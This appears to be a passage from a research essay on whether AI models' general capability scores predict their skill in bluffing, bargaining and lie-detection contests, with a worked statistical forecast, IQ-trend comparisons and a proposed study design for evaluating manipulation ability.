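Programming would seem to explain 53% of the variance in bluffing, even though the better programmers within a generation are no better at bluffing. The correlation also depends on how many generations the researcher includes. It would be 0.50 with only the first two, and 0.89 with five generations averaging 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

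The pooled data can also give bad predictions. For a model with a programming score of 6, the line that best fits the pooled data predicts a bluffing score of 2 + 0.73 × (6 − 2) = 4.9. This is too high for an exceptional programmer from the third generation, whose expected bluffing score is 4, and too low for a typical member of a fourth generation, whose expected score is 6 if the trend has continued.

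Researchers who compare primates have a similar problem. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* warns that positive correlations across species may have spurious causes, and recommends studying differences within one species. Removing the time trend serves the same purpose for AI, and most of the correlation between ordinary benchmarks remains afterward. But the contest studies so far include too few models for this check to be informative.

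### When the shared trend is enough

A forecaster can reply that the causes of the correlation hardly matter. If the first three generations improved by 2 points on both skills each time, 6 is a sensible guess for the fourth on both. The forecaster only has to assume that whatever raised both skills, such as larger models or broader training data, will keep doing so, even if programming doesn't help with bluffing. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart inflates the correlations between benchmarks, but the forecaster needs those differences between old and new models to make the prediction.

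This reply is largely right for forecasts about the next ordinary generation, though IQ scores show how such a forecast can fail. Pietschnig and Voracek estimate that crystallised scores rose by 0.36 points a year from 1948 to 1962 and by 0.30 from then until 1987. A forecast made in 1962 by extending the earlier trend would have been roughly right for 25 years, but one made the same way in 1987 would have predicted a gain of about 7 points by 2011, when the actual gain was about 1. Both kinds of score had risen for decades, but fluid gains slowed less, falling by about half, from 0.43 points a year before 1985 to 0.22 afterwards.

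An AI trend could break much faster, because a single developer can change how it trains its models within months. If one general ability underlies all the skills, they should continue to rise together. If developers have been paying to improve each skill separately, the skills will rise together only while developers keep paying for all of them. In either case, the forecast is least reliable for a model that someone has deliberately altered to remove or add a dangerous skill.

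### A worked forecast

To forecast a model's contest score from its general capability, put both scores in standard deviations from the average of some reference group of models. If r is the correlation between the two scores in that group, then

expected contest score = r × general score

95% range = expected score ± 1.96 × √(1 − r²)

For a model two standard deviations above average in general capability, the forecasts are:

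| Correlation | Expected contest score | 95% range | Chance of scoring at least 2 in contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.4 to 2.8 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 to 2.7 | 32% |

Without any information about general capability, the chance of a contest score of at least 2 would be about 2%. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore informative, though the model could still be slightly below average in contests. Neither correlation would let an evaluator rule out exceptional skill at manipulation.

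The calculation assumes that the new model belongs to the same population as the reference group, that contest scores rise in a straight line with general capability, and that they scatter around that line in a bell curve of constant width. Whether the line is straight depends on the units of capability. If capability is measured by time horizon, a contest score can't rise in a straight line with both the number of minutes and the number of doublings. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the increase in time horizon from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all previous progress combined when measured in minutes, but only 1.3 doublings.

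The formula also treats the correlation as known exactly, but the best estimate for contests so far, the 0.75 between card games and LMArena scores, has a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.93. If the correlation were 0.27, the expected contest score would be 0.5, with a range from −1.3 to 2.4. If it were 0.93, the expected score would be 1.9, with a range from 1.1 to 2.6. The best of eleven models is typically only about 1.6 standard deviations above their average, so a forecast for a model 2 standard deviations above it usually goes beyond the data.

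Even a perfect forecast on this scale would not show whether the model could beat a person. A model with a contest score of 1.2 is better than most models in the group, but they might all lose to a competent human negotiator, or all win. To find out, the forecaster would need results against people for at least some of the models.

### Testing whether contests add information

Researchers could find out whether contest scores carry information beyond general capability with a study along these lines:

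1. Choose at least 30 models from many developers, all released within about six months, and leave out near-copies.
2. Give each model two general capability scores from separate sets of benchmarks, none of which includes an opponent.
3. Have every model play several kinds of contest, such as bargaining, bluffing and detecting lies, against the same large pool of people and programs. Repeat each contest until its reliability is about 0.9.
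4. Test the models in a new kind of contest against experienced people who can adapt between rounds.
5. Predict the results of the new contest from general capability alone, and then from general capability and the earlier contests together. Record the predictions in advance and check them on developers whose models played no part in fitting the equations.

Suppose that general capability correlates at 0.7 with both the earlier contests and the new one. If the contests share nothing else, their results should correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If they correlate at 0.8 instead, adding the earlier contests to general capability as a predictor raises the explained variance in the new contest from 49% to 68%. Evaluators would then have good reason to run contests on every new model.

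The study needs two general scores because noise in a single score can make contests look more distinct from general capability than they are. This may have happened with Shadarevian and colleagues' card games. If the general score had a reliability of 0.8, the two sets of contests would correlate at 0.49/0.8 = 0.61 even if they shared only true general capability.

With general capability held constant, a study of 30 models would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the contests. It would need about 86 models to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Developers may not release that many sufficiently different models in six months. Researchers could add models from other periods and compare each model only with others from the same period.

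An experiment on a single model would test more directly what happens when a developer changes it. Researchers could take an open model and train some copies on mathematics and programming, some on negotiation, and some on unrelated text for the same length of time. Training in mathematics and programming might raise a copy's general score by one standard deviation. If the correlation across models is 0.6 and reflects a direct effect of general capability, the copy's contest score should then rise by about 0.6 standard deviations. A rise close to zero would suggest that general capability and contest skill are correlated mainly because developers have been improving both.
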